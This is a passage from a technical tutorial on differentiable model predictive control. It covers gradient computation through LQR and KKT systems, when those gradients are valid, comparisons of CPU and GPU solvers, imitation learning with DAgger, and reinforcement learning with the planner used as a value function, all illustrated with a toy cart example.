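At q = 2, the push u reaches the motor limit of 1. For larger q, the limit is active and holds u at 1, so du/dq is zero and increasing q changes only the limit's multiplier.

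### Why the gradient costs one more LQR solve

A policy with a cost map can have tens of thousands of parameters, and computing how every part of the plan depends on every parameter would be wasteful. Training needs only the gradient of a single number, the loss. The backward pass therefore solves one linear system, however many parameters there are, with the loss gradient on the right-hand side, and multiplies the result by ∂F/∂θ. On a planning problem with 113 parameters, Frey and colleagues found this about four times faster than computing the full matrix of derivatives.

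The KKT conditions of an LQR problem are a linear system. The backward pass uses the same matrix with a different right-hand side, so one can solve it as another LQR problem. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* shows that, in this second problem, the gradient of the loss replaces the linear cost terms, and the initial state and any constant terms in the dynamics become zero.

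For the two-step cart, the plan from a gap of 1.5 has pushes of 0.9 and 0.3 and predicted gaps of 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose an expert's first push is 1.0 and the loss is half the squared error in that push. The loss gradient is then −0.1 for the first push and zero for everything else. The backward problem starts from a gap of zero, keeps the quadratic costs, and adds a linear cost of −0.1 times the first push. The same recursion gives pushes of 0.04 and −0.02, with gaps of −0.04 and −0.02.

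To obtain the gradient for q, multiply each gap in the plan by the matching gap in the backward solution and add the products:

0.6·(−0.04) + 0.3·(−0.02) = −0.03

Directly differentiating the formula for the first push gives the same number. The gradient is negative, so training raises q, which makes the cart push harder.

To handle action bounds, the backward solver sets the change in every action at its bound to zero, because a small change in the parameters would not move that action. For example, from a gap of 2, the two-step plan is a push of 1 followed by a push of 0.5. The first push is at the limit, so a loss on that push alone gives no gradient. A loss on the whole plan still gives a gradient because the second push can change.

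Hard state constraints work similarly, except that the backward solver holds a combination of variables fixed instead of a single action. Slack lets that combination change. If the cart must reduce its gap from 1.5 to 0.6, a hard constraint makes du/dq zero. With a quadratic slack penalty of 10, du/dq is 0.052, and without the constraint it is 0.375.

State constraints can also make the backward system harder to solve than the forward one. *TurboMPC* (Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that ADMM adds a block to the forward matrix, which lets the solver reduce that matrix to a compact band linking only neighbouring time steps. The backward matrix has zeros in place of that block, so the same reduction generally fails when the cost also penalises changes in the action from one step to the next. The paper's solver therefore uses a general sparse factorisation for both passes.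 Computing the gradient still requires solving only one linear system, though the solve can be slower.

### When the gradient is valid

The formula for dw/dθ assumes that F is zero, that the solver has identified which constraints are active, and that the matrix ∂F/∂w has an inverse. Frey and colleagues give standard conditions under which the solution is locally unique and differentiable. The cart can illustrate each condition.

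The gradients of the active constraints must be linearly independent for the matrix to be invertible. Suppose the cart must keep a gap of at least 0.5. If the gap starts at 1.5, this constraint and the motor limit both limit the push to 1. The KKT conditions then determine only the sum of the two multipliers, so the matrix has no inverse. A designer can cause this without noticing by writing the same limit in two ways.

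The cost must curve upwards in every direction the active constraints allow, a condition called second-order sufficiency. For nonlinear problems, the curvature of the dynamics and constraints counts too. If q and r are both zero, the cart's cost is flat and the formula for du/dq divides by zero. In problems with linear dynamics, the positive lower bound on control weights from the design stage prevents this.

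Every active constraint must also have a positive multiplier, a condition called strict complementarity. This fails in the cart example at q = 2, where the optimal push would be exactly 1 even without the limit, so the limit is active but its multiplier is zero. The slope du/dq is 0.167 just below q = 2 and zero just above it, so the derivative doesn't exist at that point. Frey and colleagues' solver, acados, can smooth this corner by keeping some of its barrier term, and Zhang and colleagues use a smoothed form of ADMM.

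Exact ties of this kind are rare, but a numerical solver also has trouble near them because it must determine from imprecise numbers whether a constraint is active. TurboMPC checks the multiplier first and uses the distance to the limit only when the multiplier is close to zero. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues compared its gradients with finite differences and found some outliers. One explanation they give is that those solutions lie on a constraint boundary.

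Even when all the conditions hold, the gradient describes only the solution that the solver found. A nonlinear problem can have several local solutions, and a small change in the parameters can make the solver jump from one to another.

#### Stopping too early

The most common way to violate the assumptions is to stop the solver before it converges. Hose, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *WarpMPC*, measured the effect on a linear planning problem with an ADMM solver. They compared its gradients with finite differences:

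| ADMM iterations | Median error | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.34% | 36.72% | 53.22% |
| 100 | 0.135% | 3.914% | 8.523% |

A solution accurate enough for control can be too inaccurate for training. Hose and colleagues use 25 iterations for several of their control benchmarks, which can be enough to stabilise a robot, but at this setting one gradient in twenty is wrong by more than half. For TurboMPC, Bravo-Palacios and colleagues recommend a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ when accurate gradients matter but allow 10⁻³ for driving a car.

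If no plan satisfies the constraints, there is no solution to differentiate. If the solver crashes as a result, the training run stops, which is another reason to put slack on state constraints.

#### Leaving out the curvature of the dynamics

The gradient can be wrong even when the plan is right. iLQR and many SQP solvers use the curvature of the cost but ignore that of the dynamics, because the second derivatives of the dynamics take a lot of computation and can make the quadratic program non-convex. Ignoring them does not change the fixed point, but it does change the gradient, because the backward pass divides by the curvature.

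The slipping cart settles at a push of 0.647. With the full curvature of 1.936, du/dq is 0.334. iLQR's approximate curvature of 1.457 gives 0.444, about a third too high. The error doesn't change the gradient's sign here, but it could in a problem with many interacting variables.

Differentiating the final convex approximation gives exact gradients when the dynamics are linear, but generally not when they are nonlinear, although *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* describes it as exact. Frey and colleagues tested the approximation on a nonlinear problem with four states, one action and a parameter that affects the cost, constraints and dynamics. The approximation's gradients bore little relation to finite differences, while gradients computed with the exact curvature matched them.

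Their remedy is to use two solvers. The first finds the plan with whichever approximation works best, and the second computes the gradient using the exact curvature at that plan.

In *Differentiable Model Predictive Control on the GPU*, Adabag, Greiff and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the approximation loses accuracy, but they use it because it is easier to implement and avoids the second derivatives. They trained a controller with it that drifted a real car through puddles, so an approximate gradient can be good enough. This is easy to check on a new problem by perturbing a few parameters, solving again to a tight tolerance, and comparing the change in the solution with the change the gradient predicts.

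### Implicit differentiation and unrolling

Unrolling backpropagates through every solver iteration. It needs no KKT conditions, and standard software can do it automatically, but its memory use and running time grow in proportion to the number of iterations.

Implicit differentiation needs only the final solution. Amos and co-authors compared it with unrolling on the same iLQR solver. Unrolling was slower in both the forward and backward passes, and its backward pass time grew linearly with the number of iterations. Its forward pass also used n times as much memory, where n is the number of iterations. Hose and colleagues tried MPAX, a solver that differentiates by unrolling, on a linear problem with a 40-step horizon and found the problem too large for it.

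Amos and co-authors also call the implicit backward pass "essentially free", since it can reuse factorisations from the forward pass. Later measurements show that this depends on the solver:

- In the GPU solver of Adabag and colleagues, which reuses the forward matrix, adding the backward pass raised the time from 0.22 to 0.32 seconds.
- In acados, adding it raised the time for 128 problems from 8.6 to 21.0 milliseconds.
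- In WarpMPC, it cut peak throughput from 279,000 to 9,570 problems per second. WarpMPC factorises a second matrix for the gradient and then refines the result, in this test with 100 further solves.

Unrolling has an advantage when the solver does not reach a fixed point. Suppose a solver for the cart's one-step problem starts from zero and takes two gradient-descent steps of size 0.2. At q = 1 and a gap of 1.5, it returns a push of 0.48, while the optimal push is 0.75. Unrolling gives 0.42, the exact derivative of the returned push with respect to q. The implicit formula gives 0.51, which matches neither that derivative nor the derivative of the optimal push, 0.375.

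This matters most for dynamics models made of neural networks. According to *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, iLQR often has no fixed point with such models. A network's slope can change sharply between nearby states, so each new approximation may move the solver away from the plan the last one produced. More iterations don't help in that case. Differentiating the last iterate as if it were a solution usually gives a wrong gradient, and Amos and co-authors suggest unrolling as a reasonable fallback. The gradient from unrolling describes how the output of the unfinished calculation changes with the parameters, not how an optimal plan would change.

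Instead of solving to convergence, a fast controller can run a single SQP iteration per control step, starting from the previous plan, and refine the solution as the machine moves. Adabag and colleagues trained their drifting controller this way so that training matched operation. The resulting gradient is approximate, and it is more accurate when the state changes little between steps.

### Which solver to use

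Five solvers cover most of the choices available in October 2026. The package mpc.pytorch accompanies *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, and Adabag and colleagues developed DiffMPC.

| Solver | Source | Built for | Limits it enforces | Curvature of the dynamics in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpc.pytorch | *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* | CPU or GPU | Action bounds | Ignored |
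| acados | Frey and colleagues | CPU | Actions and states | Included |
| DiffMPC | Adabag and colleagues | GPU | None | Ignored |
| TurboMPC | Bravo-Palacios and colleagues | GPU | Actions and states | Included, with the option to approximate |
| WarpMPC | Hose and colleagues | GPU, very large batches | Actions and states | Ignored |

DiffMPC users have to put limits into the cost as penalties or let the simulator enforce them. In the drifting experiment, the simulator clipped the actions, but the planning problem did not include the bounds, so the planner could only adapt to them through training.

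#### Speed on a CPU

Frey and colleagues compared acados with mpc.pytorch and cvxpygen, which generates solver code for convex problems. They solved 128 problems with linear dynamics, eight states, four actions and a 20-step horizon, all on a CPU. The table gives the time to compute all the plans and their gradients, in milliseconds:

| Problem | acados | mpc.pytorch | cvxpygen |
|---|---|---|---|
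| Loose action bounds | 21.0 | 102 | 329 |
| Tight action bounds | 23.4 | 1,793 | 1,239 |
| 100-step horizon | 68.2 | 828 | 2,268 |
| Twice as many states and actions | 40.7 | 153 | 856 |

The row for tight bounds matters most for choosing a solver. With loose bounds, mpc.pytorch is five times slower than acados, which many projects could tolerate, but with tight bounds it is 77 times slower. A benchmark in which the bounds are rarely reached is a poor guide to solver speed for a racing car or drone that spends much of its time at its limits.

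#### Moving the work to a GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs thousands of calculations at once, but each one runs more slowly than on a CPU. A GPU is faster overall only if the solver has enough independent calculations to run. The Riccati recursion goes through the time steps one after another, so a GPU can solve many problems at once but can't speed up a single one much.

DiffMPC replaces the recursion with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution for all time steps simultaneously. Adabag and colleagues tested it on an AMD Threadripper 3990X CPU and an NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPU. Each test ran 64 simulated systems for 50 control steps, with a 40-step horizon and no limits. These are the times for a forward and backward pass, in seconds:

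| Solver | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMPC | 2.70 | 0.32 |
| trajax, an iLQR solver | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| mpc.pytorch | 3.37 | 4.46 |
| Theseus, a general least-squares solver | 81.47 | 6.19 |

The two iLQR solvers ran little or no faster on the GPU, while DiffMPC became more than eight times faster. On the CPU, trajax was faster than DiffMPC. DiffMPC's advantage therefore comes from matching the algorithm to the hardware.

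Code details can affect speed as much as the algorithm does. Adabag and colleagues found that mpc.pytorch processed a list one item at a time when it ran without limits. Fixing this cut its forward time on the GPU from 67.9 to 1.9 seconds, and the table shows the improved version. Their comparison does not include acados.

The conjugate gradient method also has its own tolerance. Adabag and colleagues consider 10⁻⁴ reasonable for many applications, although their gradients agreed closely with finite differences only at tolerances of about 10⁻⁶ or lower. Hose and colleagues found that simulations of a cart-pole, a quadrotor and a humanoid all diverged at 10⁻⁴. They used a simpler preconditioner, the step that makes the linear system easier to solve, so their result doesn't directly refute the recommendation, but it is a good reason to test the tolerance on the actual system.

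#### Where the GPU overtakes the CPU

Bravo-Palacios and colleagues compared TurboMPC on an NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPU with acados on an Intel i9-12900K CPU, using problems with action bounds. For the forward pass on a single problem, acados was the fastest solver overall. With a tight tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and tight action bounds, TurboMPC's backward pass was twice as fast as that of acados at a batch of 1,024 problems, and 2.2 times as fast at a horizon of 320 steps.

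Loosening the tolerance to 10⁻³ favoured the GPU more. TurboMPC's backward pass then overtook acados at batch sizes between 8 and 32, and its largest speedup was 15-fold, on a problem with 32 states, 16 actions and a 160-step horizon. Gradients are less accurate at that tolerance, so the twofold figure is the better guide for training. The crossover also depends on the hardware, and a server CPU with many cores would move it towards larger batches.

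WarpMPC is designed for even larger batches. All the problems in a batch have zeros in the same places in their matrices, so WarpMPC works out the sequence of operations once, in advance, and applies it to every problem in parallel. Hose and colleagues ran it on an NVIDIA H100 and reached 8,000 SQP iterations per second for a humanoid robot and up to 250,000 for simpler systems. WarpMPC outperformed its competitors in batches of at least about 2,000 linear problems or 10,000 nonlinear ones.

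In the same tests, TurboMPC did very well on small batches but ran out of memory on large ones. For the humanoid, it could not handle batches of more than 512 problems. With each solver at its best batch size, WarpMPC was six times faster than TurboMPC on a cart-pole and three times faster on a quadrotor.

The GPU's speed advantage shrinks when training needs gradients. Hose and colleagues compared an H100 GPU with a single CPU core running OSQP, an ADMM solver. On a linear problem, the GPU did the work of about 150 cores without gradients and about 60 with them. If the CPU work divides perfectly between cores, a 64-core machine would roughly match the GPU when gradients are needed. Memory also becomes a constraint, since a batch of 100,000 problems took 68.9 GiB with gradients and 16.8 GiB without.

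Limits also make batching harder because problems with active constraints can take very different numbers of iterations, and a batch that runs until every problem has converged must wait for the slowest. WarpMPC avoids this wait by giving every problem the same fixed number of ADMM iterations, but the hardest problems then get the least accurate plans and gradients.

For a policy trained on a few dozen simulations at once, acados is a sensible default, especially if the limits matter or the deployed controller will run on a CPU. TurboMPC suits larger batches, long horizons and training code that already runs on a GPU. WarpMPC makes sense for tens of thousands of parallel problems, and works best when the dynamics are nearly linear or the user needs plans without gradients. DiffMPC is an option when penalties can replace the limits.

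### Latency in the control loop

Benchmarks mostly measure throughput, the number of problems solved per second, but a machine in operation needs low latency, meaning a short wait for each plan. In its test, DiffMPC's forward pass took about 4.4 milliseconds per control step for all 64 systems, an average of 0.07 milliseconds per problem. A single problem would not finish in 0.07 milliseconds, because the GPU reaches that average only by working on many at once. For the same reason, WarpMPC's throughput of 279,000 problems per second does not indicate how quickly it could control one robot.

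Latency figures from real machines are scarcer. Adabag and colleagues conservatively estimate that replanning takes 20 milliseconds on their drifting car, with a 35-step horizon. They built this delay into the training simulator so the policy learned to drive with plans that arrive late. On the car, they replaced DiffMPC's conjugate gradient routine with OSQP. A policy can train with one solver and run with another, as long as both solve the same problem accurately enough.

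When a solver is too slow, the machine acts on an outdated plan. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues showed this on a full-size Lexus with an onboard GPU, planning a point every three metres of track. They compared TurboMPC with a controller that prepared each quadratic program on the GPU and solved it with OSQP on the CPU. At a horizon of 1,024 points, the OSQP version lost control of the car, while TurboMPC kept it on the track. TurboMPC still controlled the car with more than 8,000 points. A GPU can therefore also reduce latency for a single problem, if the horizon is long enough to provide sufficient parallel work.

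Many embedded controllers have no GPU, for reasons of cost and energy, and some can't run an optimiser fast enough. For a tiny quadrotor, Hose and colleagues therefore used the planner only to generate training data. WarpMPC generated 20 million state-action pairs in two minutes, and a network with three layers of 32 neurons learned to imitate them in about 1.4 minutes. The network stabilised the real quadrotor, but it is a generic policy that respects the planner's limits only as far as it has copied them correctly.

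## Training by imitation

Imitation gives the outer problem its simplest form. For each of many starting states, an expert supplies the actions it would plan, and training adjusts the planner's parameters until the two plans agree. The loss is the average squared difference between the planned actions:

L(θ̂) = average over x of ‖u(x; θ) − u(x; θ̂)‖²

Here x is a starting state, u(x; θ) is the expert's sequence of actions over the whole horizon, and u(x; θ̂) is the learner's sequence under its current parameters θ̂. The learner needs the starting state to plan, but the loss does not include any later states.

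### What an expert's actions reveal

Actions alone can be enough to recover the expert's cost or dynamics, because each planned action depends on where the expert expects the earlier ones to lead. In the cart example, an expert that plans two steps ahead from a gap of 1.5 pushes 0.9 and then 0.3. As long as the motor limit plays no role, the two planned pushes always satisfy

u₁/u₂ = 2 + q·b²/r

The ratio here is 3, so q·b²/r equals 1. A learner that knows q = r = 1 can conclude that b = 1 without seeing the cart move, and one that knows b = 1 can conclude that q and r are equal.

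If the learner knows neither b nor the cost weights, it can use the starting gap to find b. When q·b²/r is 1, the two-step solution makes b·u₁ equal to 0.6 times the gap, or 0.9. The observed first push is also 0.9, so b must be 1. The learner could not separate b from the cost weights using a one-step expert's pushes, so an expert that plans further ahead is easier to identify. As before, the learner can recover only the ratio of q to r.

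This reasoning requires the expert's plan, which can differ from the expert's actions. The two-step expert replans after its first push and then pushes 0.36 instead of the planned 0.3. Treating the recorded pushes, 0.9 and 0.36, as a plan would give a ratio of 2.5 and, with q = r = 1, a b of 0.71. The error shrinks with a longer horizon because replanning changes less. Pushes at the motor limit also provide less information about the parameters, since many parameter values lead to the same push.

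Most systems have no such formula, so training has to find the parameters by gradient descent, which can get stuck. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* reports a preliminary test with linear dynamics in which half of the runs got stuck.

### The pendulum and cart-pole experiments

Amos and co-authors then tested the method on a pendulum and on a cart-pole, a cart with a pole hinged to it. The experts were themselves MPC controllers. Five learners tried to imitate them:

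| Learner | Knew in advance | Learned | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM network | Nothing about the physics or the cost | All its weights | Expert's actions |
| System identification | Cost and equations of motion | Physical constants | Observed next states |
| Planner, dynamics only | Cost and equations of motion | Physical constants | Expert's actions |
| Planner, cost only | Complete dynamics | Goal state and cost weights | Expert's actions |
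| Planner, both | Equations of motion and form of the cost | Constants, goal state and cost weights | Expert's actions |

An LSTM is a neural network with an internal memory, which suits it to producing sequences. Here it took the state as input and produced the whole action sequence. The unknown cost was a weighted squared distance to a goal, with one weight and one goal value for each state and action variable. Learning the weights and the goal together proved unstable, so Amos and co-authors alternated between them every ten epochs (passes through the training data).

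"Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control" compared MPC planners with an LSTM trained on the same expert trajectories, varying the number of trajectories. It kept the model with the lowest validation loss from each run and averaged the test loss over four runs. In nearly every case, the planners imitated the expert significantly better than the LSTM did. In many cases, they also recovered the expert's true cost and dynamics. The planner that learned only the dynamics performed as well as system identification, although it was trained on the expert's actions without any state transitions.

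### Where the saving comes from

The planners had very few parameters left to learn. The pendulum has three unknown constants, the cart-pole has four, and the cost adds a few more. Even a small LSTM, with 32 memory units and two inputs, has over 4,000 weights.

The number of parameters is only part of the explanation. A straight line has two parameters, but it would imitate a pendulum expert badly however much data it had. The planners' few parameters worked because the equations around them already described the expert. In the one-step cart with b = q = r = 1, the push grows in proportion to the gap until it reaches the motor limit at a gap of 2. If every demonstration starts from a gap below 2, the data form a straight line with no sign of the limit. The planner still gets the push right at a gap of 3 because the designer built the motor limit into it, whereas a network would have to extrapolate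 from the data.

The network was trained on the same trajectories but did not receive the equations of motion or the form of the cost, so Amos and co-authors' description of it as trained on the same information is only partly true. The result is good evidence that a designer who has this knowledge should use it, but weaker evidence that planning inside the policy is the best way to do so.

To separate those two claims, an experimenter could give the network the same knowledge through pretraining. For example, they could simulate thousands of pendulums with random masses and lengths, compute the MPC solution for each, and train the network on those solutions before training it on the expert's trajectories. The comparison would count only the expert's trajectories as data for both learners.

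The experts would also need to change. An MPC expert whose cost has the same form as the planner's guarantees that some setting of the planner's parameters gives zero error, but a human pilot gives no such guarantee. The LSTM was also trained with a different optimiser from the other learners and a learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Each learner's training settings should be tuned separately at every dataset size, because a network that overfits ten trajectories may need different settings for a hundred.

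### An expert outside the model class

In the pendulum experiment with damping and wind, no choice of mass, length and gravity could reproduce the expert perfectly. Amos and co-authors found that system identification predicted slightly better than training on the imitation loss but imitated worse.

A cart with a weak spring shows how this can happen. Suppose the spring closes a fifth of the gap at every step, so that the next gap is really 0.8·e − u. With q = r = 1 and a gap of 1.5, a one-step expert that knows about the spring pushes 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.6. The learner's model has no spring, only e − b·u, and training can change only b:

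| Model | Its push from a gap of 1.5 | Gap it predicts after a push of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, with the spring | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| System identification, b = 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| Imitation, b = 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Imitation, b = 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

System identification fits a model that attributes the spring's work to the motor. The model's predictions match the data perfectly, but it overestimates the effect of a push, so the controller plans the wrong push. Imitation finds a value of b that produces the right push. Two values do this, and both give badly wrong predictions.

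A model trained for a task therefore need not be accurate to perform it well. Amos and co-authors argue that engineers rarely identify a system for its own sake and should use the loss of the final task to guide the model. This is convincing as long as the task stays the same. If an engineer later lowers the effort weight r to 0.1, the expert pushes at the motor limit of 1, and the identified model nearly matches it at 0.96. The two imitation models, which had behaved identically, now push at 0.73 and 1. A limit on the gap would also make them behave differently, because it applies to their predictions.

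Training through a planner can also aim at accurate predictions. *Imperative MPC* (He, Qiu and Geng, 2025) does this for a drone, without an expert, by reducing the difference between the predicted and measured next state.

### From toy systems to robots

Human demonstrations don't include the expert's plan or cost weights. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) describes a common solution for a robot that steers using a single camera. A network predicts the cost weights, the planner uses them to compute a path, and the loss compares this path with the one the human took. The gradient passes back through the planner to the network, so training doesn't require labels for the correct weights.

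Some recent experiments still use experts that the planner can match exactly. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues recovered the 18 cost weights of an MPC controller that keeps a humanoid robot standing. The learner used the same simplified dynamics as the expert, with 12 state variables and 6 inputs. The median imitation loss was 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the best run reached 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 40 times lower, so results varied considerably between runs even in this favourable setting. The experiment shows that the method works on larger systems with friction limits, but it did not include a comparison with a generic network.

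#### Letting the network see the plan

In a standard differentiable MPC policy, the network runs once and passes its output to the solver. *DEQ-MPC* (Gurumurthy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between the two. The network outputs waypoints, the solver runs two iterations on a plan that follows them, and the network then takes the unfinished plan as input and revises the waypoints. Six rounds are usually enough for the waypoints and the plan to settle.

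The loss sums the error between the predicted states and the expert's states over all the rounds. This helps because an active limit can block the gradient in the backward pass, but early rounds enforce the constraints only loosely, so some gradient still gets through. When Gurumurthy and colleagues added tight action bounds, a standard policy that used only the final plan trained erratically, while the alternating version remained stable.

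The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They supplied 300 trajectories each for a pendulum and a cart-pole, and 2,000 for each of four quadrotor tasks, with a tenth of the data held back for validation. In the hardest task, a quadrotor had to reach a target and swing up a hanging pole while 40 obstacles moved towards its expected position. Over 200 simulated runs per task, the alternating policies earned higher returns than standard differentiable MPC on most of the tasks.

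Gurumurthy and colleagues also measured validation error as the training set grew. Standard differentiable MPC and plain networks without a planner eventually stopped improving, while only the alternating policies continued to improve. This complicates the 2018 findings, because adding a planner did not by itself let the policy make use of more data. However, the plain networks were tested only on prediction error, so we don't know how well they would have flown.

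The team also flew a palm-sized quadrotor through virtual obstacles, three times with each policy. One alternating policy completed all three flights, while the other alternating policy and both standard ones each failed once, but with so few flights the difference could be due to chance.

#### Copying a teacher that knows more

*VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) extends ZipMPC, which trains a short-horizon planner to match a long-horizon one, to a small racing car with a camera. The teacher exists only in simulation, where it has exact track information and plans 25 steps ahead. At each step it computes two trajectories that share their first step. One is for speed, and the other must end inside the area the car can currently see, so that a safe continuation always exists.

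The student plans only six steps ahead. A network reads the track edges, curvature and obstacles that the camera has detected, remembers what has left the field of view, and corrects the planner's cost weights. The loss compares the student's predicted states and actions with the teacher's over the first few steps. On a track without obstacles, the results were:

| Controller | Imitation error | Lap time | Time per plan |
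|---|---|---|---|
| 25-step planner using the camera | 0.0103 | 7.39 s | 545 ms |
| 6-step planner, fixed cost | 0.0219 | 7.91 s | 35.3 ms |
| VIGOR-MPC, 6 steps | 0.0126 | 7.44 s | 31.6 ms |

The learned cost cut the short planner's error by 42%. The paper gives 57.53%, which is the share of the error that remained. The student nearly matched the long planner's lap time in about a seventeenth of the computing time. It learned from a single track layout, but its lap times on two unfamiliar tracks were also within 0.03 seconds of the teacher's.

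Trisovic and colleagues also trained a network to imitate the teacher directly, giving it the same inputs and training data as VIGOR-MPC but more memory units. The network crashed in 89 of 100 obstacle layouts, while VIGOR-MPC avoided every obstacle in 99 and stopped safely in the remaining one. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), direct imitation has been used on hardware in only a few cases.

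This is the clearest recent evidence in favour of the planner, and missing information is a less likely explanation for the network's poorer result than it was for the LSTM's in 2018. But the planner was not the only difference between the two systems. The network learned only from the teacher's first action, while VIGOR-MPC learned from several steps of states and actions. The planner was also given the car's equations of motion and treated the detected track edges as constraints, whereas the network had to learn from examples what an edge means.

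In a second test, performance depended heavily on the network that feeds the planner. On 100 harder layouts, an obstacle-aware version of ZipMPC completed no laps. Changing the teacher raised the completion rate to 4%. Marking which inputs were real observations and processing them in sequence raised it to 46%, and adding memory across camera frames raised it to 94%. The planner had track limits in every version, so the limits alone were not enough to get the car round the track.

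There is less evidence on sample efficiency. Trisovic and colleagues report training for 20 epochs in batches of 80, but they don't give the total number of samples and did not repeat the comparison with smaller datasets. The network's 89 crashes show that the planner made far better use of the available data, but not how much data the network would have needed to match it.

### Why fixed demonstrations fail in closed loop

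An imitation loss measures how closely the policy matches the expert on the states in the training set. In operation, the policy's own actions determine which state comes next, so a small error can lead to a state that the expert never visited. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore warns that low imitation error doesn't guarantee success in operation.

The one-step cart expert halves the gap at every step. A gap of 1.5 shrinks to 0.75, then 0.375, and the cart never passes the mark, so the demonstrations contain no negative gaps. A network that pushes slightly too hard will eventually overshoot, say to a gap of −0.1. It has no example of what to do there and may keep pushing forwards.

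Errors of this kind compound quickly. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 1% of the states the expert visits. If it recovers at once, it makes about one mistake in 100 steps. If its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states where every action is wrong, it makes about 37 on average. *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026) names compounding errors as a weakness of behaviour cloning, the usual term for supervised learning from fixed demonstrations.

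Longer training does not always help. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) reports a control experiment in which networks cloned an expert from the true state, so poor vision could not explain a failure. Training three times as long substantially improved results on most tasks. But on AllegroCube, a task for a simulated robot hand, no network succeeded in more than 7.0% of attempts, while the expert succeeded in 82.6%.

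This problem affects a planner with constant parameters less. At a gap of −0.1, any positive q and r make it push the cart back towards the mark, even if training got their ratio slightly wrong. This may explain part of VIGOR-MPC's advantage over the network, since both learned only from states along the teacher's trajectories. A cost map weakens this protection because its weights and targets can be unsuitable in an unfamiliar state.

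### Labelling the learner's own states

DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects expert labels in the states the learner reaches. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then controls the system itself. The expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would take there. These labeled states join the dataset, the learner trains again, and the cycle repeats. When the cart overshoots to −0.1, for example, the expert labels that state with a push of −0.05, and the next round of training includes the pair.

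The training states then come to resemble the states the policy visits when it runs. A policy that errs in 1% of those states makes about one mistake in 100 steps, because the states that follow a mistake now have labels too.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh train their constrained driving planner to imitate a neural teacher, gradually giving it control. At first the teacher drives every simulated car, which is behaviour cloning. The student then takes over more and more cars until it drives them all, and the teacher labels every step throughout. Starting with the teacher in control keeps an untrained student from filling the early data with crashes.

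The loss compares only the first action of the student's plan with the teacher's. It divides the errors in acceleration and steering by half their respective permitted ranges, so that both count equally. A first action carries less information than a whole plan, as in the cart example, but here the vehicle model is fixed, so training does not have to identify it.

DAgger needs an expert that can label any state with an action. Recorded human driving can't provide this, and a human labeler would have to judge what to do in a situation that someone else had created. A neural teacher can label states almost instantly. A long-horizon planner can also label them, but at the 545 milliseconds per plan that Trisovic and colleagues measured, computing 100,000 labels one after another would take about 15 hours.

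A planner used as the teacher may also find no plan that meets its constraints. Trisovic and colleagues discard training sequences where this happens. With DAgger, that would often remove the moments just before a crash, when the student most needs a label. Adding slack to the teacher's state constraints would let it return the least bad action instead.

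## Training by reinforcement learning

Where no expert can label the states a policy reaches, training has to learn from what happens after each action. Reinforcement learning supplies a cost or reward at every step, but that number doesn't directly show how to change the planner's parameters. Researchers have taken three main routes:

- treat the planner's optimal cost as a forecast of future cost, and correct the forecast
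- put the planner at the end of a policy that learns by trial and error
- differentiate the reward through a simulator and the planner together.

### The planner as a value function

Solving the inner problem gives a plan and its total cost. In *Data-driven economic NMPC using reinforcement learning* (2020), Sébastien Gros and Mario Zanon use that cost as an estimate of the value function. (NMPC is nonlinear MPC, and "economic" means the cost measures something the operator cares about directly, such as energy, rather than distance from a reference.) Fixing the first action and optimising only the rest of the plan gives an action value, Q(state, action).

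Q-learning corrects this estimate after every step. It adds the cost just paid to the planner's value for the new state, and subtracts the action value from before the step. The difference, δ, shows how far the estimate was too low. The update is

θ ← θ + α·δ·∂Q/∂θ

where θ is the parameter and α the learning rate. The derivative takes little work. The plan already minimises the cost, so a small shift in the plan leaves the cost unchanged to first order, and only the direct effect of θ counts. Q-learning therefore needs no backward pass through the solver.

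In the one-step cart example with b = r = 1, training adjusts the planner's q, starting from 1. The real cost of each step always uses q = 1, and the aim is to minimize the total over all future steps. From a gap of 1.5, the planner's optimal push is 0.75, with a forecast cost of 0.5625. The real cost of that step is also 0.5625, but it leaves a gap of 0.75, from which the forecast cost is another 0.1406. The first forecast was therefore 0.1406 too low. Its derivative with respect to q is half the squared remaining gap, 0.281, so with α = 1 the update raises q to 1.04. Repeated updates take q to 1.618, the weight that makes the one-step planner match an infinite-horizon planner.

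#### Why a wrong model can still give the best policy

Gros and Zanon also proved that a planner with the wrong dynamics can produce the optimal policy if its cost is flexible enough. Suppose one unit of push really closes one unit of gap, but the planner's model has b = 0.5. Ignoring the motor limit, the true optimal values are

V*(e) = 0.618·e²/2

Q*(e, u) = 1.618·(e − u)²/2 + u²/2

Now give the planner V* as its terminal cost and use the following cost for each step:

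ℓ(e, u) = Q*(e, u) − V*(e − 0.5·u)

The term e − 0.5·u is the gap that the wrong model predicts. In a one-step plan, the terminal cost adds V* of that gap and the step cost subtracts it. Only Q*(e, u) remains, so the planner picks the truly optimal push, 0.618·e. In a longer plan, the V* terms cancel in the same way at every step, leaving Q* for the first action plus a penalty for each later action that is worse than optimal. The planner can reduce those penalties to zero, so they don't affect the first action.

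Multiplying out the cart's new cost gives

0.5·e² − 1.309·e·u + 1.232·u²

The middle term multiplies the gap by the push, so the cost must include a weight on their product. A cost that penalises each variable separately cannot reproduce Q* with this model.

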